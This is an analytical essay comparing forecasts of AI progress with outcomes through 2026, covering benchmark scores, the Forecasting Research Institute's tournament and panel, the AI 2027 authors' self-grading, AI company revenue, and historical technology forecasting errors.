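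People who expected rapid AI progress forecast 2025 well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with those of Steinhardt's paid forecasters.

| Benchmark and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
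| MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

The 2025 errors are smaller, and one is in the opposite direction. The respondents volunteered through an AI newsletter and social media, so their forecasts show that the pace of progress was foreseeable without showing that most people foresaw it.

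### The persuasion tournament and the longitudinal panel

Most participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament did not foresee it. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute has compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
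| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups scored about the same across all subjects. Neither group's typical member beat a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

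Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did.

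The first checks on the longitudinal panel, LEAP, show the same pattern. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The same experts did not expect AI to reach eight-hour tasks until 2030.

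In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and even that was well above the average forecast. Todd chose which questions to discuss, so these results don't show how accurate the panel was overall, but the errors on these benchmarks are too large for selection alone to explain.

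The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

AI has since probably caught up with the forecasters who underestimated its progress. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall a podcast in which the election forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. By July 2026, AI had probably matched them on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, according to the institute's *AI models have likely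 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

AI 2027, a prominent forecast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, overall, events were moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to 75% as more data arrived.

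The figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% of the predicted pace, but they averaged by category because they consider compute less informative about AI's abilities. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph they originally published. Their forecast for software repair was clearly too high. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

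Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had median forecasts later than the dates in their scenario, *AI 2027*, so progress slower than the scenario's doesn't mean that their forecasts were too early. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, which is in line with Kokotajlo's median at the time.

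In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. In February, that effect had been one of the predictions running behind. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

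The people who made these predictions also graded them, and they have an interest in the result. But they published every prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculations with different weights.

### Revenue, growth and jobs

Forecasters have found AI's economic effects harder to predict than its benchmark scores. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found a similar pattern among Americans of that period, who predicted the effects of new technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves.

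AI companies' revenue has been the largest surprise, and the error has consistently been in one direction.

| Annualized revenue | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey of 421 people) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
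| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (LEAP superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for the first of these forecasts. Many had started from an out-of-date figure and assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. Even if they had tripled the right starting figure, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

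Effects on the wider economy have been small so far, as most forecasters expected. Todd notes that neither GDP nor employment shows a large change. This is consistent with the revenue figures, since $30 billion is about 0.1% of American national output, and even an error of half that sum would not be visible in national statistics. At the end of 2025, AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks, slightly more than the typical LEAP forecast of 4%.

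Some forecasts of AI's social and financial impact were too high. The survey's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value four months later.

### Why the errors of the 1960s ran the other way

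Forecasters of the 1960s are remembered for expecting too much. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also notes that computers and wireless telephones surprised even some of their inventors and promoters.

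Part of this reputation comes from how people asked the questions. Kahn and Wiener predicted that each item on their list would exist by 2000. An item that arrived in 1975 counts as a success, so the list can only show that they expected too much. A forecast like the AI researchers' date of 2054 has the opposite bias when someone checks it early. An observer in 2026 can find out that the date was too late, but not that it was too early. Questions about a quantity on a fixed date give the fairest evidence of whether forecasters expect too much or too little, because the answer can turn out higher or lower than the forecast. The benchmark and revenue questions are of this kind, and most of the errors forecasters made on them were underestimates.

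RAND's panel in 1964 expected automation to displace a quarter of the workforce within about fifteen years and a machine to pass its IQ test by 1990. The panel had no measurements of machine intelligence to extrapolate from, and it underestimated how much computation machine intelligence would take. The situation was different by 2021, when AI was improving along with computing, the field in which the old forecasts had been most accurate or too cautious. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament still repeated the division that Kay describes, expecting too little of software and too much of hydrogen plants.

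Space forecasts failed for another reason. Forecasters extrapolated from the progress of the early 1960s, which depended on rising spending, but NASA's budget peaked in 1966. Spending on AI was still growing quickly in 2026, so recent AI forecasts have been tested only while spending was rising. Their errors could change direction if that growth stops.

### Whether short-run scores say anything about the long run

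So far, forecasters' accuracy on questions about 2025 gives little indication of whose forecasts for 2050 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 survey as those who expected them later.

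People can agree about the next benchmark score and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, whose timelines are much longer. They disagree mainly about how closely benchmarks track progress toward AI that can do human work. More benchmark results won't settle that, but data on what AI does in real jobs might.

But the tournament's correlation mixes AI with nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen, and its AI questions are more informative on their own. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. For a reader who began by trusting both groups equally on AI progress, that result alone would raise the weight on the experts' view to 79%. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives odds of about 65 to 1, which is far too strong because the same improvement in language models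 caused all four results, so they are not independent. The right odds are somewhere between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1, and they apply only to the speed of progress, since an expert could be right about the Olympiad and wrong about whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

A short-run record is a better guide to short forecasts than to long ones. Forecasting 2028 from 2026 is much the same task as forecasting 2025 from 2023, so someone whose two-year forecasts have repeatedly underestimated AI should probably predict earlier dates in the next one. A forecast for 2050 depends on things that no forecasting question has yet tested, such as whether spending can keep growing and how governments will react. In Fye and colleagues' study, the success rate of forecasts fell by more than half beyond ten years, even though the scoring rule allowed larger errors on longer forecasts.

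The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. *AI 2027*'s authors made a forecast that can be checked sooner. In November 2026, they all thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027.
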